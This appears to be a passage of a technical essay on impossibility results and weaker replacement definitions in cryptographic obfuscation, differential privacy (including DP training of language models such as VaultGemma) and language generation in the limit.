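The most serious of these results concerns the uses of obfuscation. If secure private-key encryption exists, then for at least one secure scheme, anyone can extract the key from any program that encrypts with it. Diffie and Hellman's suggestion therefore fails for some private-key schemes, whatever definition of obfuscation one adopts. The same is true of some digital signature schemes.

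But these are worst-case results, and Barak and colleagues concede that their counterexample is "somewhat contrived". They left open whether an obfuscator could succeed if the program may fail on a small share of inputs. The theorem also does not rule out obfuscating some useful programs. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) describes several virtual black-box obfuscators for password checks, which accept one secret string and reject all others. In the simplest, the program stores a scrambled version of the password, scrambles each attempt and compares the two. Its security proof treats the scrambling function as perfectly random. A designer who only wants to hide a password can therefore keep the strong definition, but a tool for all programs needs a different one.

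### A definition that looked unattainable and useless

Barak and colleagues proposed one in the same paper. An indistinguishability obfuscator must make equivalent programs look alike. For any two programs P and Q that have the same size and compute the same function, and for every efficient attacker A,

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(Q)) = 1]| is negligible in their size.

Virtual black-box security implies this guarantee, since a simulator limited to queries gets identical answers from P and Q. The converse is false, and the impossibility proof doesn't apply to the weaker guarantee. Someone who receives an obfuscated copy of a counterexample program can still reconstruct its source code, but they get the same source code whichever equivalent version the obfuscator started from, so they can't tell which version it was.

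A slow obfuscator of this kind searches through all programs of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first that computes the right function. It therefore gives the same output for equivalent programs of that size, but the search takes exponential time. Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that the search would be fast if P = NP, so a proof that fast indistinguishability obfuscation is impossible would also prove P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Such a proof was therefore unlikely to appear soon.

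A construction seemed just as unlikely. Barak illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One program checks this for a given even number by trying all the possibilities. Another program, padded with dummy instructions to the same length, answers "true" without calculating anything. If the conjecture is true, the two programs are equivalent, so a fast obfuscator has to make them indistinguishable, even though mathematicians have failed for centuries to prove that they always give the same answer.

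The definition also seemed useless, as the vacation example shows. To conclude that the obfuscated email program hides the key, we apparently need an equivalent program that doesn't reveal it. But if the owner of the key had such a program, she would hand it over without obfuscation.

### The best-possible argument

Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that the equivalent program only needs to exist. Let P be the email program and Q any equivalent program of the same size, even one that nobody has written. An attacker can't distinguish O(P) from O(Q), so whatever he learns from O(P) he could also learn from O(Q). Anyone who holds Q can compute O(Q), because the obfuscator is fast. Q therefore already reveals everything that O(P) reveals. This is true of every Q, so O(P) reveals no more than whichever equivalent program of that size reveals the least. If a longer equivalent program would reveal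 even less, the owner can pad P to that length with dummy instructions before obfuscating it.

They called this property best-possible obfuscation and proved that, for fast obfuscators, it is equivalent to indistinguishability obfuscation. This equivalence is a strong argument for the weaker definition. The output of any rival obfuscator is itself one of the programs Q, so with enough padding, an indistinguishability obfuscator hides at least as much as the rival does.

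However, the guarantee only compares a program with its equivalents, so if every equivalent program reveals the secret, the best possible one does too. Goldwasser and Rothblum give an example in which an obfuscator meets the definition perfectly but protects nothing, because all the programs in the class are easy to read. The programs are ordered binary decision diagrams, which are simple flowcharts that examine the input bits in a fixed order. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, which a computer can find quickly. An obfuscator can therefore reduce each diagram to the smallest one, so that equivalent diagrams become identical. If the diagram checks a password, anyone can still read the password by following the arrows to "accept".

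The new definition also has to exclude attackers with unlimited computing power, as semantic security does. If a fast obfuscator could make even simple logical formulas indistinguishable to such attackers, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists consider that very unlikely.

### Recovering the uses

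The best-possible argument doesn't prove that any particular secret is safe. In 2013 Amit Sahai and Brent Waters introduced punctured programming, a technique for proving that in many cases. It can, for example, turn a private-key encryption scheme into a public-key one.

In the private-key scheme, the owner holds a key K for a pseudorandom function F, whose outputs look random to anyone without K. To encrypt a message m, she picks a random 128-bit string r and stretches it to a 256-bit string t with a pseudorandom generator. The ciphertext consists of t and the message masked with F(t), as in a one-time pad. To decrypt, she computes F(t) and removes the mask. To let everyone encrypt, she publishes an obfuscated program that contains K, takes m and r as inputs, and outputs the ciphertext.

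Now suppose that an attacker has this program and intercepts a ciphertext whose first part is t*. The security proof changes his situation in small steps, none of which he can notice:

1. Replace t* with a truly random 256-bit string. The generator's outputs look random, so the attacker can't tell.
2. The generator has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among 2²⁵⁶ strings, so the new t* is almost certainly not one of them. The published program will therefore never compute F(t*), whatever anyone enters.
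3. Replace K inside the program with a "punctured" key, which computes F everywhere except at t*. The program still computes the same function, so indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that the attacker can't tell.
4. To someone who has only the punctured key, F(t*) looks random, so it masks the message as well as a one-time pad would.

The attacker learns nothing about the message in the final situation. He can't distinguish that situation from the real one, so he learns nothing in the real one either. The punctured program is the equivalent program that seemed to be missing. It appears only in the proof, and the owner couldn't have published it in advance because it depends on t*.

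Sahai and Waters's construction doesn't contradict the theorem that some private-key schemes leak their keys to anyone who has an encryption program, because they didn't try to convert every scheme and could choose one that allows puncturing. Public-key encryption already existed, but they also achieved deniable encryption, an open problem since 1997. It lets a sender who is forced to explain a ciphertext produce convincing evidence that it contained a different message. According to Barak, later papers recovered "many (though not all)" of the desirable applications of virtual black-box obfuscation.

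### From a candidate to established assumptions

Also in 2013, Sanjam Garg and five colleagues, including Sahai and Waters, published the first candidate obfuscator for all circuits. Fully homomorphic encryption lets people compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, so users could run an encrypted program, but the output would also be encrypted and they couldn't read it without the key. Garg's group therefore used a less secure kind of encryption that also lets users test whether two hidden values are equal. They hoped this test would reveal the program's output and nothing else.

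They called their construction a candidate because its security depended on new and little-studied assumptions. Barak notes that the paper that introduced the underlying encryption tool already contained an attack on some natural definitions of the tool's security, and that later papers extended the attack. Much as with defences against adversarial examples, for several years nobody had proved the new definition unattainable, but attempts to meet it repeatedly ran into problems.

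In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed an indistinguishability obfuscator from assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years in other contexts. One assumption is that a large system of linear equations is hard to solve when a small fraction of the equations contain errors. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called this "a pretty amazing theoretical result". Like semantic security, the guarantee is conditional, but it depends on several specific assumptions, whereas private-key encryption needs only one-way functions.

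It also doesn't extend to attackers with quantum computers. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) note in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* that the constructions from well-founded assumptions are insecure against them. Researchers are looking for replacements based on lattices, the mathematical structures behind most encryption meant to resist quantum attack. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* that all the current lattice-based candidates rely on new assumptions, many of which other researchers have already broken. There is therefore no well-founded protection yet for a program whose secret has to last for decades.

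### What the weaker definition does not recover, and what it costs

When a software company obfuscates a program to hide a valuable algorithm, the obfuscated program reveals no more than the least revealing equivalent program of similar size. But the company usually doesn't know how much that equivalent program reveals. To show that a specific secret is safe, someone has to find a proof for that specific program, as Sahai and Waters did for theirs.

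Indistinguishability obfuscation makes it harder for companies to trace pirated copies of a program by hiding a mark in each copy they sell. Barak and colleagues proved that an indistinguishability obfuscator defeats every such scheme in which the mark leaves the program's function unchanged. A pirate can obfuscate his marked copy, and the company can't find the mark because the result is indistinguishable from an obfuscated unmarked copy padded to the same length. A mark that changes the program's output on a secret input may survive.

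The biggest obstacle is the size of the obfuscated program. The definition allows it to be polynomially larger than the original, which can still make it enormous. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reports that in an early line of constructions the size grew roughly as s¹⁰·⁹², where s is the size of the original formula, and that researchers later reduced this to s⁵. Doubling the size of the formula multiplied the obfuscated program's size by about 1,900 at first and by 32 after the improvement.

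Few people have tried to run an obfuscator of this kind. The table gives figures from Barak, the magazine Communications of the ACM, and *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, an article in the podcast newsletter Zero Knowledge about Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation.

| Implementation | What it obfuscated | Cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apon and colleagues, 2014 | 16 OR gates | 31 GB | Barak |
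| A scheme from 2016, now considered insecure | A program that accepts a single 80-bit input | Over 10 GB of memory and 3 minutes to run | Communications of the ACM |
| Machina iO | A 4-bit circuit | 50 GB and over 6 hours | Zero Knowledge |

If the four bits in the last row are the circuit's inputs, there are only 16 possible inputs, and anyone could list its whole behaviour in a 16-row table. These figures may also understate the resources needed. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (July 2025), Sora Suegami of Machina iO listed the limitations of the team's software. The software encrypted only a key stored in the program, omitted a step that full indistinguishability obfuscation requires, and used security settings that were possibly too optimistic. If the 50 GB figure comes from that version, complete obfuscation would require more.

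The newest work, *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025), replaces one expensive step with matrix multiplications and estimates that this makes the step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. That step now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the estimated running time, but the remaining steps are so slow that the paper's June 2026 version still describes indistinguishability obfuscation as "far from practical". The scheme also depends on a new assumption introduced in the paper. *Machina iO*, a roadmap from the team's research group, PSE, includes obfuscating programs of 64 bits or more in its 2026 plan and puts the project's overall progress at 10%.

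Sahai told Communications of the ACM that the overhead of the construction from established assumptions was too high even to estimate. Boaz Barak was more hopeful in the same article, because researchers have made other cryptographic tools about 20 orders of magnitude faster than their first versions. That is a reasonable argument for continuing the research, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to hide a program this year. The vacationer would do better to run her email program on a server she controls and let her colleague send it messages. The colleague never receives the code, so the theorem about obfuscation doesn't apply, but the vacationer has to keep the server online and protect it from intruders.

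## Changing the definition to a different comparison: privacy

Semantic security and indistinguishability obfuscation are weaker forms of the secrecy that designers first wanted. Researchers studying statistical databases faced a similar impossibility proof and responded by changing the comparison in their definition.

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a goal for databases that publish facts about a population, such as a census. Nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from the database that they couldn't learn without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) gives a proof, by Dwork and Moni Naor, that no useful database can meet this goal if attackers have auxiliary information, meaning anything they know from other sources.

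### Why a useful database cannot meet Dalenius's goal

In Dwork's example, the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio host, is a sensitive fact, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. He learns little from this alone, but once he looks up the average in the database, he knows her exact height.

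The general proof replaces the remark with an encrypted hint. Suppose the database lets its users learn the answers to four yes-or-no questions that nobody could have guessed in advance, and that the answers are 1011. The secret about some person is 0110. Somebody who knows both gives the attacker a hint with a 1 wherever the two strings differ, which is 1101. This hint is the secret encrypted with a one-time pad, and the answers are the key. Without the answers, the hint is useless because it is compatible with all sixteen possible secrets. Once the attacker gets the answers from the database, he flips the bits of the hint wherever the answers have a 1 and gets 0110.

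Real answers are partly predictable, and the database may add noise to them. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) handles the predictability by extracting a shorter, nearly random key from the answers. It handles the noise with error-correcting codes, which let the attacker recover the same key from slightly wrong answers. Noise therefore doesn't stop the attack if the answers remain accurate enough to be useful. Limiting the attacker's computing power doesn't stop it either, since the attacker needs little more than an ordinary user does.

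The theorem assumes that the database is useful, meaning that users learn something from it that they couldn't predict. A database that publishes nothing, or only random digits, meets Dalenius's goal. Dwork and Naor write that "the obstacle is usefulness itself." Encryption can achieve semantic security because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. But the intended reader of a public statistic may also be the attacker, so a key can't give access to one and not the other.

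Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived", because his hint fits one particular database. But the same problem arises with less contrived attackers. An insurer who knows that an applicant smokes, and then reads a study linking smoking to cancer, has learned something about her health. Since the study's sponsors can't control what insurers know, and a study that taught readers nothing would be pointless, they can only change the definition of privacy.

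### Comparing the output with and without one record

Gross's height leaks even if she isn't in the database, because the average hardly depends on her. Deleting her record therefore can't protect her. The database's owner can only control the additional risk from including her record, and Dwork's new definition limits that risk.

Dalenius compared an attacker who has access to the database with one who doesn't. Differential privacy compares the outputs of one procedure on two data sets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. The procedure M must involve some randomness. It is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible outputs,

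Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The inequality also holds with the two data sets swapped, so it limits decreases as well as increases. For small ε, e^ε is close to 1 + ε. Suppose an insurer will consult the output before deciding on a woman's application, and would refuse her with probability 10% if her record were missing from the data. With ε = 0.1, including her record can raise that probability to at most about 11.1%. She may still be refused because of what the study found about smokers, but staying out of the study wouldn't have prevented that.

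The formula has no term for the attacker, so the guarantee holds whatever he knows and however much computing power he has. Even if he knows everyone else's record, the output has nearly the same distribution with and without the remaining one. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) contrasts such worst-case guarantees with defences against adversarial examples that work only until an attacker adapts to them.

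Repeated use weakens the guarantee predictably. Two releases with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy the definition with ε₁ + ε₂, so an owner can set a total "privacy budget" and stop answering questions when it runs out. Groups get less protection than individuals, because the factor can reach e^(cε) if c records change.

### Two ways to meet the definition

Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, satisfies the definition. Suppose a researcher asks 10,000 people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, she tells the truth. If it lands tails, she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Her answer is therefore true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

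A tax evader says "yes" with probability 3/4, and anyone else does so with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, and for "no" it is 3 in the other direction, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Suppose the researcher initially thought a respondent had a 20% chance of being an evader, which is odds of 1 to 4. A "yes" triples the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, so the respondent can still plausibly deny being an evader.

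The researcher can nevertheless estimate the total. If a share p of the population has evaded tax, the expected share of "yes" answers is

(3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2.

If 35% say "yes", the estimate of p is 20%. Its standard error is about 1 percentage point with 10,000 respondents and about 10 points with 100, so the method is much more accurate for large groups.

Respondents need this much noise because they don't trust the researcher with the truth. If they do, the researcher can collect exact data and add noise only to the published result. Dwork proved that noise scaled to the result's sensitivity, the most that one record can change it, is enough. If the sensitivity is Δ, noise with a typical size of Δ/ε gives ε-differential privacy, provided that larger errors are exponentially less likely. A count has sensitivity 1, however many people are in the data. A histogram also has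 sensitivity 1 if D′ lacks one person's record, because each person is counted in only one bar.

Applying this method to Dwork's example shows how much weaker the new definition is. Suppose the database covers 1,000 Lithuanian women with heights between 120 and 220 centimetres. Changing one record moves the average by at most 1 millimetre, so with ε = 1 the typical error is also 1 millimetre. An attacker who has heard the remark about Terry Gross still learns her height to about the nearest millimetre.

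### Data from a person and data about a person

Researchers have disagreed about whether this loss is acceptable since at least 2011, when Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala published *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. Their objection concerns records that depend on one another. Suppose ten relatives share a house, and a contagious disease infects either all of them or none. A database publishes the number of cases at their address with ε = 1, and the published number is 11. The noise was 1 if all ten are ill, or 11 if none are. Noise of 1 is e¹⁰ times as likely as noise of 11, or about 22,000 times. An attacker can therefore be almost certain that each relative is ill, even though changing any one record changes the probability of a given answer by a factor of at most about 2.7.

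Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal report a practical attack of this type in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*. They inferred where users of Gowalla, a social network, had been by combining differentially private answers about location data with knowledge of who the users' friends were. They concluded that the definition implicitly assumes independent records and proposed adding more noise when records depend on one another.

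Frank McSherry, who developed the definition with Dwork, replied in the comments below their article that it makes no such assumption, and that the inequality also holds for dependent records. Differential privacy conceals the data that come *from* a person, but it was never meant to conceal everything *about* her. Relatives who publish their genomes reveal much of hers, and McSherry doubted that she has a right to stop them. Mittal answered that engineers apply differential privacy to social and genetic data without noticing the distinction, so users may not get the protection they expect.

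McSherry is right about the theorem, and the factor of e¹⁰ in the household example is what the rule for groups allows. Mittal's point about expectations is also correct, and it affects what a designer should treat as one record. If she treats each household as one record, the largest change in the count is 10 instead of 1, so she needs ten times as much noise for the same ε.

She can't protect against every possible dependence in this way, because that would restore Dalenius's goal. In a lecture, Machanavajjhala (2012) summarised the result as a no-free-lunch theorem: nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what the attacker knows. He and Kifer had already proposed a framework called Pufferfish, in which the designer states which facts are secret and which dependences are plausible. Liu and colleagues' method also needs such information,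 and they acknowledge that underestimating the dependence is a problem. Differential privacy doesn't need these assumptions because its guarantee is weaker.

### How large may ε be?

The definition allows any value of ε, but a large enough value gives almost no protection. The table shows the most an attacker can learn about a yes-or-no fact in one record if he starts out thinking both answers are equally likely and the other records contain no information about it.

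| ε | e^ε | Highest probability he can reach, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 99.9999% |

In 2017 outside researchers calculated that Apple was collecting data from iPhones with an ε of 14 per day. McSherry told Wired that such a guarantee was close to pointless, and Apple disputed the calculation. The US Census Bureau later chose a total ε of 19.61 for the 2020 figures that states use to draw electoral districts.

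People who defend large values of ε point out that it is an upper limit, and that real attacks usually achieve much less. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared only once in each pass through the data. With enough noise for an ε of 1,311, it no longer learned them, even though that value guarantees practically no privacy.

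But the experiment measured whether the model could complete a sentence, and a determined attacker has other methods. The formula is reassuring by itself at ε = 1, but at ε = 14 nearly all the reassurance has to come from other evidence. A designer who relies on such tests for that evidence is again trusting a record of failed attacks, which a formal definition was supposed to replace.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

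A trained model is also an output computed from people's data, so the definition applies to it without change. The usual method works on the gradients, which indicate for each training example how the model's parameters should change to fit that example better. At each step, the training program does the following:

1. It picks a random batch of examples and computes a separate gradient for each.
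2. It clips the gradients, shortening any that is longer than a fixed length C. No example can now contribute more than C to the sum.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise, in proportion to C, to every parameter's total.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the parameters.

Clipping limits the sensitivity to a known value, so the program can calculate how much noise is enough. Choosing batches at random also helps, because most steps don't use a given example, and an attacker can't tell which ones do.

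The analysis usually allows a small exception, δ:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

δ should be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. A program that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies this inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, although it violates somebody's privacy.

Papernot describes another method, PATE, which is easier to explain to users. The designer divides the data among many separately trained models, which vote on each new input. One person's record affects only one model, and so at most one vote. Adding a little noise to the vote count hides that vote when the models largely agree. When they disagree, the noise may change the outcome, so accuracy falls most on unusual inputs.

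### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters trained entirely with clipping and noise. Google's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), called it the largest open model trained this way from the start. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) still uses it as the example of a model with privately trained foundations.

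The technical report, by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), also titled *VaultGemma*, states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences, so δ is slightly larger than one over the number of sequences. A method that published one random sequence in full could therefore meet the stated guarantee. The actual training method doesn't fail in that way, because with noise of this kind the same run also satisfies the inequality with a somewhat larger ε and a much smaller δ.

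Each step used about 518,000 sequences. The batches were this large because the noise affects every parameter. The noise was typically about 0.61 · C per parameter, so over a billion parameters its total length was about 0.61 · C · √(10⁹), or 19,000 · C. A batch of 1,000 sequences could contribute at most 1,000 · C, which is far smaller than the noise. A batch of 518,000 can contribute up to 518,000 · C if its gradients agree. This is also why Sinha and McKenna recommend a much smaller model and much larger batches than one would use without privacy.

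The table compares the result with a larger version of GPT-2 and with a similar model that Google trained without noise. The figures are percentages from the technical report.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
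| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. The comparison is fair for the science questions, but the older model does much better on HellaSwag. In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, while all the non-private Gemma models sometimes did.

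The guarantee covers each sequence rather than each person. The training program could include the same document up to seven times, and it treated each copy as a separate record. For something that appears in seven sequences, the rule for groups allows a factor of e¹⁴, about 1.2 million, which is the value McSherry found pointless. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better when the designer knows which data belong to whom. Designers usually don't know this for text from the web.

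### The cost in facts

According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence. The definition requires this, and it is desirable for a private address. But the definition requires the same for an obscure fact about malaria that appears in only one sequence.

Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model makes false statements about facts it hasn't learned, rather than leaving them out. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles, then used a language model to split each article into single claims and check them against the original. For articles on science, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. GPT-2 predates all of those articles, whereas VaultGemma had probably trained on them.

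They also further trained an older model, GPT-J, on articles about recent AI systems. Its share of correct claims about these systems rose from 32.9% to 37.7% with ordinary training, but only to 33.8% with ε = 16. With ε = 8 it was 31.6%, no better than before the training. Human raters also found more errors in the private model's work, at least for the better articles, though they often disagreed with the automatic checker about individual claims. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads the model's predictions over more possible words, including wrong ones.

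Repetition can compensate for the noise, up to a point. In the experiment with fictional capitals, when ε was 30, GPT-2 learned a fact only if it appeared 60 times in each pass through the data. When ε was 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. These experiments were tiny, with five facts for each frequency, and Google's VaultGemma evidently learned many common facts with an ε of 2 by using far larger batches. A hospital training a small model on its own records can't use batches that large.

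Many designers partly avoid this drawback by starting from an ordinary model and adding noise only when they train it further on sensitive data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues object that this leaves the original training data unprotected, and that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security.

### What no private learner can do

So far the drawbacks have been matters of degree. But differential privacy also has its own impossibility theorem, which concerns one of the simplest tasks in machine learning, learning a threshold rule. Such a rule assigns the label 0 to every number below a cutoff and 1 to every other number. A hospital might use one to decide which temperature readings call for treatment. Without privacy, a few hundred labelled readings are enough for an error rate of about 1%, because the learner can put the cutoff anywhere between the highest reading labelled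 0 and the lowest labelled 1. But a cutoff chosen this way lies right next to some patient's reading.

Suppose the possible readings are the whole numbers from 1 to N. In data set j, half of the n patients have the reading j and the label 0, and the other half have the reading j + 1 and the label 1. Only the cutoff between j and j + 1 fits, so a good learner must return it with a probability of at least, say, 1/2. Changing all n records turns this data set into data set 1, and each change can reduce the probability by at most a factor of e^ε. Given data set 1, the learner must therefore still return cutoff j with a probability of at least (1/2) · e^(−εn). This holds for all N − 1 cutoffs, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so

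n ≥ ln((N − 1)/2) / ε.

With ε = 1 and readings stored as 64-bit numbers, n must be at least 44. If there are infinitely many possible readings, no number of patients is enough.

This short argument covers only learners that return a threshold and have no allowance δ. In 2019 Noga Alon, Roi Livni, Maryanthe Malliaris and Shay Moran proved that thresholds on an infinite domain cannot be learned privately even with a small δ and a learner that may return any rule. For a finite domain of N points, they showed that the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to log\* N, the number of times the logarithm must be applied to N to get down to 1. The theorem also covers other classes that contain thresholds, such as classifiers that separate points in a plane with a straight line.

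A designer should check the theorem's premises before giving up, as with adversarial examples. Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, and log\* N is only 5 even when N is 2 to the power 65,536, so this lower limit is negligible on real machines. The theorem also concerns only learners that must succeed for every distribution of the data. Training with clipped gradients and noise guarantees privacy for every data set but doesn't guarantee accuracy for every distribution, so VaultGemma doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem also doesn't explain VaultGemma's weak scores, which better methods may improve.

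### A little public data

A designer who does need accuracy for every distribution can instead drop the assumption that every example needs protection. In *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data* (2019), Alon, Raef Bassily and Moran studied learners that also have some examples from people who don't need privacy.

To learn a threshold, the learner sorts the public readings, which don't need labels, and considers only one cutoff between each pair of neighbours. This makes the list of candidates finite, however many readings are possible. If there are enough public readings, few patients fall between any two neighbours, so one of the candidates is nearly as good as the best possible cutoff. The learner counts each candidate's mistakes on the private data, adds noise to the counts, and returns the candidate with the lowest noisy count.

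The same approach works for every class of rules learnable without privacy. For thresholds, getting within α of the lowest possible error takes roughly 1/α public examples and 1/α² private ones. If α is 1%, that means about 100 public readings and 10,000 private ones, ignoring constants and logarithms. Alon, Bassily and Moran also proved that the number of public examples can't be much smaller for any class that can't be learned privately.

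The public examples have to come from the same population as the private ones, so the hospital would need about a hundred of its own patients to give up protection for their readings. Text from the web is easier to obtain, but it may come from a different population, and many of the people it describes never agreed to its use.

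## When a replacement definition still serves its purpose: language generation and unlearning

Designers can make any unattainable definition attainable by weakening it enough, since every system satisfies a definition that requires nothing. Being attainable is therefore not enough to justify a new definition. For example, indistinguishability obfuscation leaves a password readable if every equivalent program reveals it, and differential privacy with an ε of 14 guarantees almost nothing, although both definitions work well in other cases.

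Three tests help separate a sound replacement definition from one that only avoids the impossibility result. The new definition should still prevent the harm, or support the use, that made people want the original property. It should exclude trivial systems, which satisfy the wording without doing anything useful. Someone should also be able to check whether a system meets it. All three tests are hard to pass in research on learning a language from examples and on making a trained model forget some of its data.

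### Identifying a language

In 1967 Mark Gold asked whether a learner can work out a language from valid sentences alone. In his model a language is a set of strings, and whole numbers can stand in for the strings. An adversary picks one language from a list the learner knows, then reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as each string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language the adversary picked. It never sees an invalid string and never finds out whether its guesses are right. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, every guess is correct.

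Gold proved that no learner can do this even for quite simple lists. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) reviews a proof that uses arithmetic progressions, but the same idea works with a simpler list. Suppose the list contains "all integers" and, for each i = 0, 1, 2, …, "all integers from −i upward". The adversary begins with 0, 1, 2, 3. If he continued upward forever, the language would be "0 upward", so the learner must guess that at some point. As soon as it does, he reveals −1 and continues upward from where he stopped. The learner must eventually guess "−1 upward", at which point he reveals −2, and so on. Continuing this way, he reveals every integer, so the right answer is "all integers" and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

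In 1980 Dana Angluin determined exactly which lists allow identification. Apart from a requirement about computability, each language on the list must have a telltale, a finite sample from that language that none of its proper subsets on the list contains. The number −3 is a telltale for "−3 upward". "All integers" has no telltale, because every finite sample has a smallest number, say −500, and "−500 upward" contains the whole sample. So no finite sample can prove that the language is "all integers", and a learner that guesses it when the true language is smaller will never see evidence against the guess.

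### Generating from it instead

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's game but changed the goal. After each revealed string, the algorithm outputs a string of its own. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to the language and hasn't yet been revealed by the adversary. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of infinite languages, meaning any list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

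In the integer example, the generator only has to output a number larger than any revealed so far. Every language on the list that contains the revealed numbers also contains this larger number, so the generator is correct from the first step without having to identify the language the adversary chose.

Other lists offer no such shortcut. An obvious method is to generate from the first language on the list until a revealed string rules it out, then move to the next. But if the list begins with "all integers" and the truth is "0 upward", nothing the adversary reveals will ever rule out the first entry, and the generator may produce negative numbers forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this by preferring smaller languages. At step t it does the following:

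1. It takes the first t languages on the list and discards those that lack a revealed string.
2. It marks a remaining language as critical if it lies inside every remaining language that comes before it on the list.
3. It outputs an unrevealed string from the last critical language.

To see why this works, suppose the true language is number z in the list. If an earlier language lacks one of the true language's strings, the adversary must eventually reveal that string, and the algorithm then discards the earlier language. After finitely many steps, the only earlier languages left contain the whole true language, so the true language is critical. Any later critical language is a subset of it. From then on, the algorithm generates from the true language or a subset of it, so every output is valid.

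### What a valid generator may leave out

This definition is a good replacement for someone who only wants new valid strings. It excludes the most obvious trivial solution, repeating the training data, because only unrevealed strings count. However, a generator of English could still satisfy it by writing "One comes before two", "Two comes before three" and so on forever.

The integer generator is hardly better. It never outputs a number below the first one it received, which leaves out infinitely many integers if the language is "all integers". The adversary can also make it skip most of the larger ones. Suppose the adversary reveals the next power of ten at every other step and fills in the missing numbers at the steps between. The generator then produces 2 and 3, 11 and 12, 101 and 102, and so on, so it outputs only twelve of the integers below a million.

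No one can tell from a generator's outputs whether it meets the definition, because the definition allows any finite number of errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a stronger guarantee for finite lists, where a number of examples fixed in advance is enough to make every later output valid. For infinite lists, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that the number of examples needed can depend only on the true language, which the user doesn't know, and not on the order in which the adversary reveals the examples. They also proved that an algorithm can't achieve this in general if it can only check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm needs only such checks, but it provides the weaker guarantee.

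### How much breadth is possible?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm tends to generate from smaller and smaller parts of the language, and asked whether every valid generator must lose breadth in this way. Several groups have answered this question using different definitions of breadth.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proposed the strictest definition. It requires that, from some point on, the set of strings the generator could output is exactly the true language. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently proposed a weaker definition, exhaustive generation. If the adversary stops at some late time and the generator continues alone, everything the adversary has revealed, together with everything the generator has produced or will produce, must cover the language, and only finitely many future outputs may be invalid.

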